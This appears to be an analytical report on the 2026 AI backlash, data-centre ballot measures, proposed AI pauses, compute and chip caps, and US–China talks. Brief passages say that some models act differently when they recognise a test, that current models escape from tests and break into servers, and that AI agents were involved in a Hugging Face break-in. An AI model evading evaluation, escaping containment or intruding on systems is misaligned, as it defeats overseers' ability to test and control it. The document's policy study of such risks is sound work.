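Magyar Nemzet reports that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute thinks fear of AI is outpacing experience with it, because a third of respondents had never or only rarely used it. If he is right, opposition should fade as more people use AI. However, young adults use AI the most, and in the AP-NORC poll those under 30 were more worried about its pace than those over 60.

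### Did AI decide the election?

People who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast may not vote on that basis, because doing so could mean giving up a candidate they prefer on taxes or immigration. Neither party had much of an advantage on the issue in September, when AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

Democrats then won control of Congress. They also won the governorships of Texas and Georgia for the first time in decades, with candidates who had campaigned partly for a halt to data-centre construction, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute thought the results looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

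In NBC News's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. But *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that voters could call several issues crucial, and that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy were bigger concerns. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republican voters agreed with the Democrats in opposing a new data centre in their area, but still voted mainly for Republicans.

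The best evidence that the issue helped Democrats is an August survey of 1,000 adults, which its researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. People who opposed data centres in their community planned to vote Democratic for the House of Representatives by 48% to 25%. Opposition was still linked to voting Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But many Democratic candidates were campaigning against data centres, so some voters may have adopted the view of a candidate they already liked.

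Individual races are hard to interpret. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, announced a halt to new data-centre permits but lost to Gina Hinojosa, who called it a pause "in name only". Kelly Ayotte, the Republican governor of New Hampshire, also called for a moratorium and won. Voters may have thought Abbott changed his mind too late, or they may have been voting mainly on other things. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) also lists the cost of groceries, corruption and violence by immigration officers among voters' urgent concerns.

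Data centres are also partly an economic issue, because people blame them for higher electricity bills. Michigan's new Democratic senator, Abdul El-Sayed, campaigned against them as part of a wider affordability problem. Such an issue can decide a close race without being anyone's main concern. If 2% of voters switch from the Republican to the Democrat because of it, the margin changes by four points. Data centres could plausibly have decided some races, but Democrats would probably have done well even if they had not been an issue.

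### What the local measures restrict

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November, and 40 went against the industry, according to the National Law Review. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. More than half of the measures were in Ohio. Other counts differ because they cover other dates or include incomplete results. Ruddock, for example, mentions votes in thirteen states.

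Some of the successful measures banned or halted construction, including charter amendments against very large data centres in several Ohio towns, which passed with more than 70% of the vote. Many others only set conditions, although Mother Jones described every successful measure as a ban or halt on construction. The most common type, especially in the Midwest, limited a site's electricity demand, typically to 25 megawatts. That would allow an ordinary data centre but not the huge campuses that AI companies want. Other measures required voters to approve large projects, protected farmland or halted construction temporarily, for example for 180 days in one Maine community.

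A record of 40 out of 41 also exaggerates how much of the country is closed to data centres. The United States has more than 19,000 municipalities, and people tend to put a measure on the ballot where they are already fighting a project. More local votes were due before the end of the year, and campaigners may try again in Ohio, where a proposed statewide measure failed to qualify for the 2026 ballot.

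Opponents had been obstructing data centre projects long before the election. Data Center Watch, which tracks the disputes, found that opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 American projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash*. These figures include projects that were only delayed, so they don't show how much computing capacity was lost. The number of organised opposition groups doubled to 833. Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant.

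### States and Congress

State governments could restrict much more capacity than towns can. Texas alone accounts for about a quarter of the data-centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030. After Abbott's halt there, the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits, and officials then shut down the automatic system that was issuing them. Hinojosa has promised a proper moratorium. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for a pause, and Oregon has already suspended certain permits for new and expanded data centres.

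These were mostly promises in December, because the new governors had not taken office. Several of the proposed moratoriums would last only until legislators passed rules on things like power and tax breaks, so a governor could keep the promise and still allow most projects a year later.

A national halt would be harder to avoid. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* reports that the bill would immediately stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed safeguards covering jobs, the environment and other concerns. It would also restrict exports of AI chips to countries without comparable safeguards, making it harder for companies to build the same data centres abroad.

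The bill targets AI more directly than the local measures do, but it is still not a capability cap, because companies could keep training larger models in their existing data centres. It was unlikely to pass from the start, because the Trump administration wants to build data centres faster.

### How much could this slow AI?

Developers have several ways around local limits. State law often gives them vested rights, so a new rule can't cancel an approval they already hold. The data centres for the next few models may well have such approvals, in which case the votes would mainly affect later data centres. Developers could also generate power on site, which would address complaints about the electricity grid, although a cap on a site's total demand might still block the project.

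A company that can't build in one town can try another town or state. Building abroad is riskier, because Trump threatened after the election to penalise American companies that did so. If he follows through, he would make the local limits more effective, even though he opposes slowing AI.

The limits may also help some AI companies. The National Law Review reports that data centres that already have approvals and power are becoming more valuable, because new competitors will find it harder to build. A company that already has plenty of computing power could gain relative to its rivals even if overall progress slows a little.

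Simple arithmetic gives a sense of the possible delay. Suppose a company's computing capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year without the restrictions, but only twofold with them. The slower rate is an assumption, not an estimate of what the votes will do. The time needed for tenfold growth is

log 10 / log 2.5 ≈ 2.5 years, or log 10 / log 2 ≈ 3.3 years,

so the restrictions would delay it by about ten months. A hundredfold increase would arrive about 19 months late.

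The company might still release its next models on time by using more of its computing capacity for training. Suppose it had planned to use 40% for training and the rest for serving customers. With the slower growth, it could do all the training it had planned by raising that share to 50% after one year and 78% after three. After three years, it would have less than a fifth of the capacity it had planned for customers, though still nearly three times what it had offered them at the start. It would lose a lot of revenue, so the restrictions would put growing pressure on the company, but this might take years to slow its models.

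A statewide ban might delay AI development by only a few months. If Texas stopped all its planned data centres and none moved elsewhere, national capacity in 2030 would be roughly a quarter below plan. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the country would make up that gap in about four months, and at twofold growth in about five. This estimate uses data centres' power capacity as a stand-in for computing and assumes that other states keep building. If they also stopped, the delay would be much longer.

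### Bills, water or AI itself?

Krueger argues that voters objected to more than power bills and nearby construction, and that they want AI development itself paused. Some polling supports this. CBS News's exit polls found that people who thought AI did more harm than good opposed data centres in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. In the October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres anywhere in the country. People worried only about noise and views would have little reason to oppose data centres in other states.

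But people can object to a distant data centre without objecting to AI, because the centre's electricity demand may raise bills across a region and its emissions affect everyone. The August survey is more direct evidence, because respondents explained their opposition in their own words. Some 28% mentioned the environment, including water, 15% mentioned their quality of life and 10% mentioned utility costs. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and its industry, so environmental and local complaints came up about four times as often.

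Those answers may understate hostility to AI. People often give the reason that seems most respectable at a town meeting, and a council can act on complaints about noise but not on fears of superintelligence. The text of the local measures is also weak evidence of how voters feel about AI, because a town has power over land and buildings and couldn't have paused AI development even if all its voters wanted to.

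The Talking Points Memo commentary *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes fear of AI and opposition to data centres as distinct ways of opposing the same thing. This seems closer to the evidence than Krueger's reading. Many people hold both views, but opposition to data centres is more widespread and has much more to do with electricity, water and land.

Companies can address many local complaints without slowing down. Some have offered to cover increases in electricity bills and pay for the infrastructure their data centres need. Platformer notes that critics have often overstated the water problem, so better information might also reduce opposition. If local anger faded, campaigners for a pause would lose many of their allies, much as protests against nuclear weapons faded once most tests moved underground. Krueger thinks a moratorium on data centres isn't enough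 and would restrict AI chips instead.

### The new freeze campaign

In December a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development. It modelled the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s and gave it a budget of at least $1 million, according to WPXI. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that Congress works slowly and that a pause would give it time to write good laws. He expects that once a few more politicians abandon the position that companies should be free to develop AI as fast as they like, support for it will collapse suddenly.

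Irreplaceable's demand would limit AI development directly, which almost nothing on the November ballot did. People can also understand it without knowing anything about computing. That simplicity was one of the strengths of the nuclear freeze movement, which Irreplaceable has chosen as its model. But the freeze movement was much better at winning public support than at stopping the arms race. It won votes in nine states, then got only a nonbinding resolution through the House.

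The new campaign has some advantages. Leaders of AI companies have publicly called for a slower pace, and some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing ways to slow development. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants her party to put a pause on advanced AI at the top of its agenda in January. But the leading proposals in Congress in December were safety standards, independent testing, incident reports, transparency rules and a "kill switch" for shutting down dangerous systems. Most of these would leave companies free to build more capable models, and lawmakers hadn't agreed on which to pass.

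## What would a capability cap restrict, and would it hold?

Irreplaceable calls for a halt to frontier AI development, but a law would have to specify what inspectors should check, and they can't measure the capability of a model that doesn't exist yet. A cap could be based on the compute or chips used for training, test results, the use of AI in AI research, or whether a developer has permission to start. Several bills and laws already use these criteria, though mostly to supervise development rather than limit it.

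### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it in advance from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run. Belfield explains that governments can use it as a proxy for abilities that may be unknown until after training. A high compute threshold also avoids restricting small developers.

The developer would report the figure, and a regulator would compare it with records from data centres. Under one proposal Belfield describes, auditors would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use without seeing the company's work.

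A fixed threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. To restrict the same level of capability, a regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill, would apply its main duties to developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and would let the regulator raise that figure but not lower it.

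Lower thresholds are also harder to enforce. Suppose one chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the rate of a good recent chip.

| Size of training run | Chips needed to finish in about 230 days |
|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 100,000 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 10,000 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1,000 |

Hiding 100,000 chips is hard, but 1,000 would fit in an ordinary data centre. *Is a pause enforceable?*, which introduces the paper *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point at which training runs become too small to police.

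Companies can also make models more capable in ways the count leaves out. The FRONTIER Act sensibly counts fine-tuning and later rounds of training, but a model can give better answers when it uses more compute on each question. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, giving the small model some of the larger one's ability with relatively little compute.

### How much time would a compute cap buy?

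Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. If a cap freezes training compute, it grows only threefold. The time needed for a hundredfold gain is then

log 100 / log 15 ≈ 1.7 years without the cap, or log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years with it.

If methods improve sixfold a year, the cap buys less than half as much time.

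| Yearly improvement in methods | Hundredfold gain without a cap | With compute frozen | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.7 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 6x | 1.4 years | 2.6 years | 1.2 years |

These rates are all uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found in November 2026 that total AI computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold in a year. Companies can increase training compute faster than that by moving chips from other work, but only until they run out of chips to move. If training compute grew 2.6-fold a year and methods improved threefold a year, a hundredfold gain would take about 2.2 years without a cap. Freezing compute would then delay that gain by two years instead of two and a half.

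The rate of improvement in methods is even less certain, because a cap could change it. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one. If a cap on large runs cut the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, a hundredfold gain would take more than 11 years. But a cap on individual runs would leave companies with plenty of chips for small experiments. AI could also speed up the research. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models faster, partly with AI's help, so estimates based on past rates may be too low. The 4.2 and 2.6 years are therefore poor forecasts, but they show that a compute cap alone probably wouldn't hold AI at its present level for long.

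### Controlling the chips

*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a plan that would ban training above a compute threshold and move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres. Because chips are easier to count than calculations, inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Equipment in the data centres would check for banned training and tampering, and rival countries would verify each other's compliance. The plan would also restrict research into more capable AI, since better methods would allow more capable systems to be trained without crossing the threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the full text of an example treaty and a way to introduce it in stages.

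Some controls could be built into the chips themselves. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each new chip. Each would block essential operations unless it received up-to-date authorisation, so disabling one wouldn't unlock the chip. Another proposal would slow communication between chips outside an approved group, to prevent them from being combined into a large cluster. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), that restriction doesn't exist yet, and its long-term value is doubtful. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, but the methods are improving quickly.

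The most ambitious chip proposal is the "hardwired pause", from a paper that Krueger wrote with a team of 26 researchers. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making "inference-only" chips. Inference means running a finished model, whereas training changes the model's parameters. Wesley Holliday, a co-author, told Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that these chips would restrict the operations that training needs, and that the pause might last 10 years. People could keep using approved models, and a stolen or smuggled chip would be of little use for training a new model.

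One version of this chip would have a single model's parameters built into it. The Next Platform (2026) reported in February that Taalas, a 25-person company, had launched such hardware after spending only $30 million on research and development. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, which shares three authors with the hardwired-pause proposal, explains that these chips have limited appeal today because new models replace old ones so quickly. A pause would solve that problem, but a dangerous flaw in a model built into a chip would be hard to fix.

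Governments would also have to control the chips that already exist. Krueger says the team's analysis suggests that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of them. His co-author William Fithian argues that there are extensive records of the chips, because businesses report expensive equipment to the tax authorities. He adds that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and that a training run of that size would be hard to disguise as other work.

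It matters a great deal whether governments find 99% or 99.9% of such chips. Suppose the world has 20 million of them, an invented but plausible figure. If governments found 99.9%, 20,000 would be missing, and someone who gathered all of those would need about two years to match a five-month run on 100,000 chips. If governments found only 99%, 200,000 would be missing, and matching the same run would take ten weeks.

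No government has tried a census like this, so the 99.9% is an estimate of what is possible. The records would also help little if officials were slow to act on them, and recent enforcement is not very encouraging. The Singapore company Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist only in late November.

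The paper proposing the hardwired pause lists several weaknesses in its plan. Tools for checking that existing chips aren't being used for training are still in development. Producing the new chips would take time, and the companies that own approved models could become protected monopolies. The paper also considers only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other has paused. Fithian thinks other countries could slow a superpower that refused to pause, but would find it much harder to impose a pause on it.

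Better training methods are probably a bigger threat to the plan. If they improved threefold a year, they would be about 59,000 times as efficient after ten years, and a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about two. At 1.5-fold a year, it would still need about 1,700. Two chips is an extreme figure, because some improvements may work only in large runs. But a ten-year pause would also need research into training methods to slow sharply. The Mint article accounts for this by making the length of the pause depend on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

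Inference-only chips also don't limit the harm existing models can cause. Companies could use more of these chips to run many more agents for longer.

Some supporters of a pause would design the agreement so that cheating takes a long time. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did this by limiting Iran's uranium and equipment, so that it would have needed about a year to make enough material for a bomb. *AI breakout time* proposes a similar design for AI and argues that the Iran deal broke down for reasons largely unrelated to this mechanism. That may be true, but Trump withdrew from the deal less than three years after the countries agreed on it, in 2018, and a well-designed AI cap could also fail because a government withdraws.

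### Testing models and restricting research

A test-based cap would come closest to limiting capability itself. The developer, an independent auditor or a government institute could test a model on difficult tasks during and after training, and the developer would have to stop if the model crossed a danger level. *Coordinated Pausing* considers how several developers could pause together after one of them found such a model.

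The main problem with a capability cap is that by the time a test finds a dangerous ability, the model already exists and somebody could steal it. A frontier model's capabilities may not be obvious even immediately after training, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. Testers may also miss an ability that better prompts or tools would bring out, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Frequent tests during training would help, but a model could still exceed the cap between tests.

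A limit on automated research would target AI that helps build its successors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would scan users' prompts and models' outputs for banned research. This would work only if inspectors monitored nearly every relevant cluster, because running a model takes relatively few chips. The software would also have to infer a request's purpose, since a request to make code run faster could come from a bank or from someone improving a training method.

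The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simpler rule for a temporary pause, under which companies would have to use all their compute to run models for outside customers. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing without having to interpret anyone's research. The rule would stop training, but it would also stop internal safety experiments unless it exempted them. Customers could still use the models for their own AI research.

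A government could also require developers to get permission before training a model. In Belfield's proposal, developers would at first only notify the regulator of large training runs, then also submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval, as is required for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. The regulator would examine the model's expected capabilities, the security arrangements and the plans for testing. As with new crops in Europe, nothing could go ahead until it was approved. But the regulator would depend heavily on the developer's predictions, and it would still need to monitor chips to catch anyone who trained without permission.

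### Which bills would limit development?

The Sanders–Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, uses most of these methods. Its temporary halt has a threshold of 10²⁵. Belfield puts GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵, so the halt would cover models far below today's frontier. Once the new department had written its rules, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to AP.

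The permanent ban depends on capability. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, it would cover even AI that only matched human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition is so broad that a strict regulator might decide a current model already meets it. A lenient regulator, however, could always find a task at which people were still better. Because individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty", developers would need a much clearer threshold.

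The FRONTIER Act would mostly supervise development. Developers would have to publish reports on their models and report serious incidents, and the biggest would have to hire licensed auditors. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart". Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, promised protection "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The auditors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model could pass with a higher risk.

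The bill's one real limit on development is that the commerce secretary could suspend work on a model, even inside the company, if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90 days, though the secretary could renew it after a new finding. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office gives a maximum civil penalty of $10 million a day for each violation.

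This power might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. If the model was large enough for the bill to cover it, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control. But to suspend the model, the secretary would have had to find an imminent risk of much greater harm than the agents caused.

Critics also doubt that the government could enforce the bill quickly, a complaint made in the title of *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The advocacy group ARI points out that the system of auditors would take years to set up, while the bill would override certain state laws at once. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. Her version would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican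 co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. The changes would add supervision rather than a cap, but the disclosures could give a later Congress the information it needed to write one.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers to be able to suspend or shut down their advanced systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that companies would also have to plan responses to incidents, from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. A company that met these requirements could still build a more capable model.

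The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers and require them to restrict a model's availability in the European market, withdraw it or recall it. These measures could cost an American company a lot of money, but it could still train the model in Texas and sell it outside the EU.

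| Bill or law | What brings a model under it | Strongest measure | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | About 10²⁵ operations, or human-level capability | Halt until rules exist, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Limits it |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Renewable suspension of a dangerous model | Mostly supervises it, with an emergency limit |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An advanced AI system | Duty to maintain a means of shutdown | Supervises it |
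| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Removal from the European market | Supervises it and can restrict sales |

### Would a pause store up a sudden jump?

*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a pause would increase the chance of a "fast takeoff", in which one or a few AI systems suddenly become much more capable and gain immense power. People would then have less time to notice problems and respond.

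Suppose a cap limits training runs for three years, but companies keep buying chips and their capacity grows 2.6-fold a year. When the cap ends, they could put about 18 times as much compute into the next run. Methods normally improve threefold a year as well, so that jump equals nearly a year and a half of normal progress in compute and methods combined. Under a complete halt to training, better methods could also go unused until the halt ended. If research continued at full speed, the combined gain would be about 475-fold, or three years of progress.

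Even if capabilities jumped when the cap was lifted, companies would be no further ahead than they would have been without the pause. But they would have missed the experience of building and using the models in between, which might have exposed problems while they were small. Governments could reduce this loss by raising the cap in steps.

The size of the jump depends heavily on what the cap restricts. A reader commenting on an AI Impacts article suggested that many technologies don't store up progress this way because research is the bottleneck, but that AI's bottleneck may be compute, which keeps getting cheaper. This is a good argument against capping training runs while chip production continues, but a much weaker one against the hardwired pause, which would stop production of training chips and gradually retire the old ones. Factories would need time to resume making training chips,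 and governments could control how quickly they did.

*AI pause will likely backfire* also warns that safety researchers would have to test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models. This argument was more persuasive when GPT-4 was a frontier model. Today's models escape from tests and break into servers, so researchers would have plenty to study during a pause. The hardwired-pause proposal also includes internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work. These would help, but they would also be an obvious place to hide forbidden research.

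### Who could abuse a power to shut AI down?

In June 2026, the American government showed that it could already take a leading model offline. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday, and it was unavailable by Friday. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* reports that the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to the model, even by foreigners inside the United States. The apparent trigger was concern about a way around the model's safeguards, after a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The government didn't publish its reasons. According to Mandiner, Lieu complained that Commerce had "awkwardly" resorted to an export law.

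An official could use such a power to punish a company rather than to prevent a disaster. A federal judge found that the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were retaliation for its public criticism, which makes this risk hard to dismiss. The Cato Institute warns that a government could also shut down models because it dislikes their output. Cato wants the law to name a single responsible agency, set a clear threshold for catastrophic risk, and require the government to prove its case to a judge before shutting down a model. It accepts that free speech protections could slow the response to an emergency, and suggests faster court review for urgent cases.

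The FRONTIER Act includes some of these protections. The secretary would have to give written reasons for an order, justify it at a hearing if the company asked for one, and lift it once the danger passed. The Act's damage threshold uses the same figures as an Anthropic proposal that Cato discusses. But the definition doesn't specify how probable the harm has to be, so two officials with the same evidence could disagree about whether the risk was "material".

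The bill also fails Cato's main test, because the secretary could act before going to a judge. The secretary could choose the officer who ran the hearing, and courts generally couldn't intervene until a final order. A company could therefore lose up to 45 days, slightly more than the six-week delay that Amodei called "very substantial". One possible compromise is to borrow from American surveillance law, which lets the attorney general authorise surveillance immediately in an emergency but requires an application to a court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let the government stop a dangerous model at once and put the case before a judge within about a week.

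Officials could also abuse the power, for example by suspending a critic's model while ignoring a similar one from a company they liked. The FRONTIER Act excludes risks from the federal government's own lawful activities, which could leave military uses outside the emergency power. A compute cap would give officials less discretion, because the limit of 10²⁶ operations would be the same for every company. But it would be a cruder measure of danger, and it could protect the companies that were ahead when it began if it stopped smaller ones from catching up.

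## What stands in the way of a slowdown?

One big obstacle is that no AI company wants to stop alone. By autumn 2026 the heads of several leading companies had said they wanted a slower pace, but each had rivals who might carry on. A limit that treats every company alike would remove this obstacle. Governments have the same problem with each other.

### When would two rivals both pause?

Suppose two rivals, either companies or countries, each decide whether to pause or continue. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

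| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 2 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, A does better by continuing whether B pauses (4 instead of 3) or continues (2 instead of 0). B is in the same position, so both continue and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by pausing.

Now suppose that whoever continues expects to lose *c* from an accident. If *c* is below 1, continuing is still the better choice whatever the other side does, and if *c* is above 2, pausing is. Between 1 and 2, the better choice depends on what each side expects the other to do. For example, if *c* is 1.5 and B pauses, A gets 2.5 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 0.5 by continuing and 0 by pausing. So A should pause only if it thinks B probably will.

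If *p* is the chance that B pauses, A expects 3*p* from pausing and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) − *c* from continuing. Pausing is better when

*p* > 2 − *c*.

A has to be more than 80% sure of B at *c* = 1.2, but only more than 20% sure at *c* = 1.8. Fear of an accident can therefore make up for some lack of trust, and when that fear is weaker, inspections can help build the trust A needs.

This assumes that the accident hurts only a side that continues. That is roughly true of a lawsuit, but a superintelligence that escaped human control would also hurt the side that had paused. Suppose one developer is enough to cause the disaster and a second adds nothing to the danger. Against a rival that continues, A then gets −*c* by pausing and 2 − *c* by continuing, so continuing wins however large *c* is. Pausing is better only when

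*p* > 2 / (1 + *c*),

or more than 50% if *c* is 3 and 20% if *c* is 9. More fear still helps, but it can't persuade a side that is certain its rival will continue. People who fear superintelligence most therefore have a good reason to work on verification, as well as asking individual companies to stop.

Real rivals are in a somewhat better position than A and B because they choose repeatedly. One can pause for a few weeks and see whether the others follow.

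### What the companies have offered each other

In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer announced a pause in response. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI.

Later that year, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the game, a company that doesn't trust its rivals to stop would make the same choice.

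Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, followed by industry coordination on pace and finally cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed unilaterally to accepting evaluators. According to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with Amodei, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also accept evaluators with "employee-like access".

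Evaluators don't slow AI development by themselves, but if they could tell other companies whether a training run had stopped, they would raise *p*, which the companies need most. Coordinating on pace is harder, because an agreement between competitors to delay their products can raise problems under American antitrust law, even if the reason is good. Congress could exempt safety agreements. Otherwise, a cautious company lawyer might advise against joining them.

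Anthropic lost time against close rivals when it delayed training for six weeks, which is some evidence against some people's suspicion that executives who call for limits mainly want to protect their lead. The suspicion could still be right, but warnings also come from companies that aren't clearly ahead. On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Wang said researchers would have to leave the "default path", but his warning doesn't commit Meta to a pause.

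### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI. The White House said the talks would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

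Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

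After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned the new agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

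Even if both countries keep this promise, it restricts only how armies use AI. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition" and that America had to stay ahead (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Seven weeks before the summit, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

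Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new position for him. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. China's official news agency said Xi had called for the countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

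After two months of talks, the United States and China had agreed on a way to warn each other about accidents, much as other countries did after Chernobyl, but not on a way to check whether the other had stopped a training run. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Disputes over chips make it harder for the United States and China to trust each other. American export limits could lengthen the country's lead, giving its companies more time to slow down, but they also look like an attempt to win the AI race. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

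American policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, enough for eight clusters of 100,000 chips each. As of May none had shipped, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

Trump's cabinet disagrees about these sales. Support has grown in both parties for adding stricter chip limits to the annual defence bill. Chinese officials must find it hard to tell whether the United States wants to sell to China, hold it back or negotiate with it.

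### Does rivalry justify going faster?

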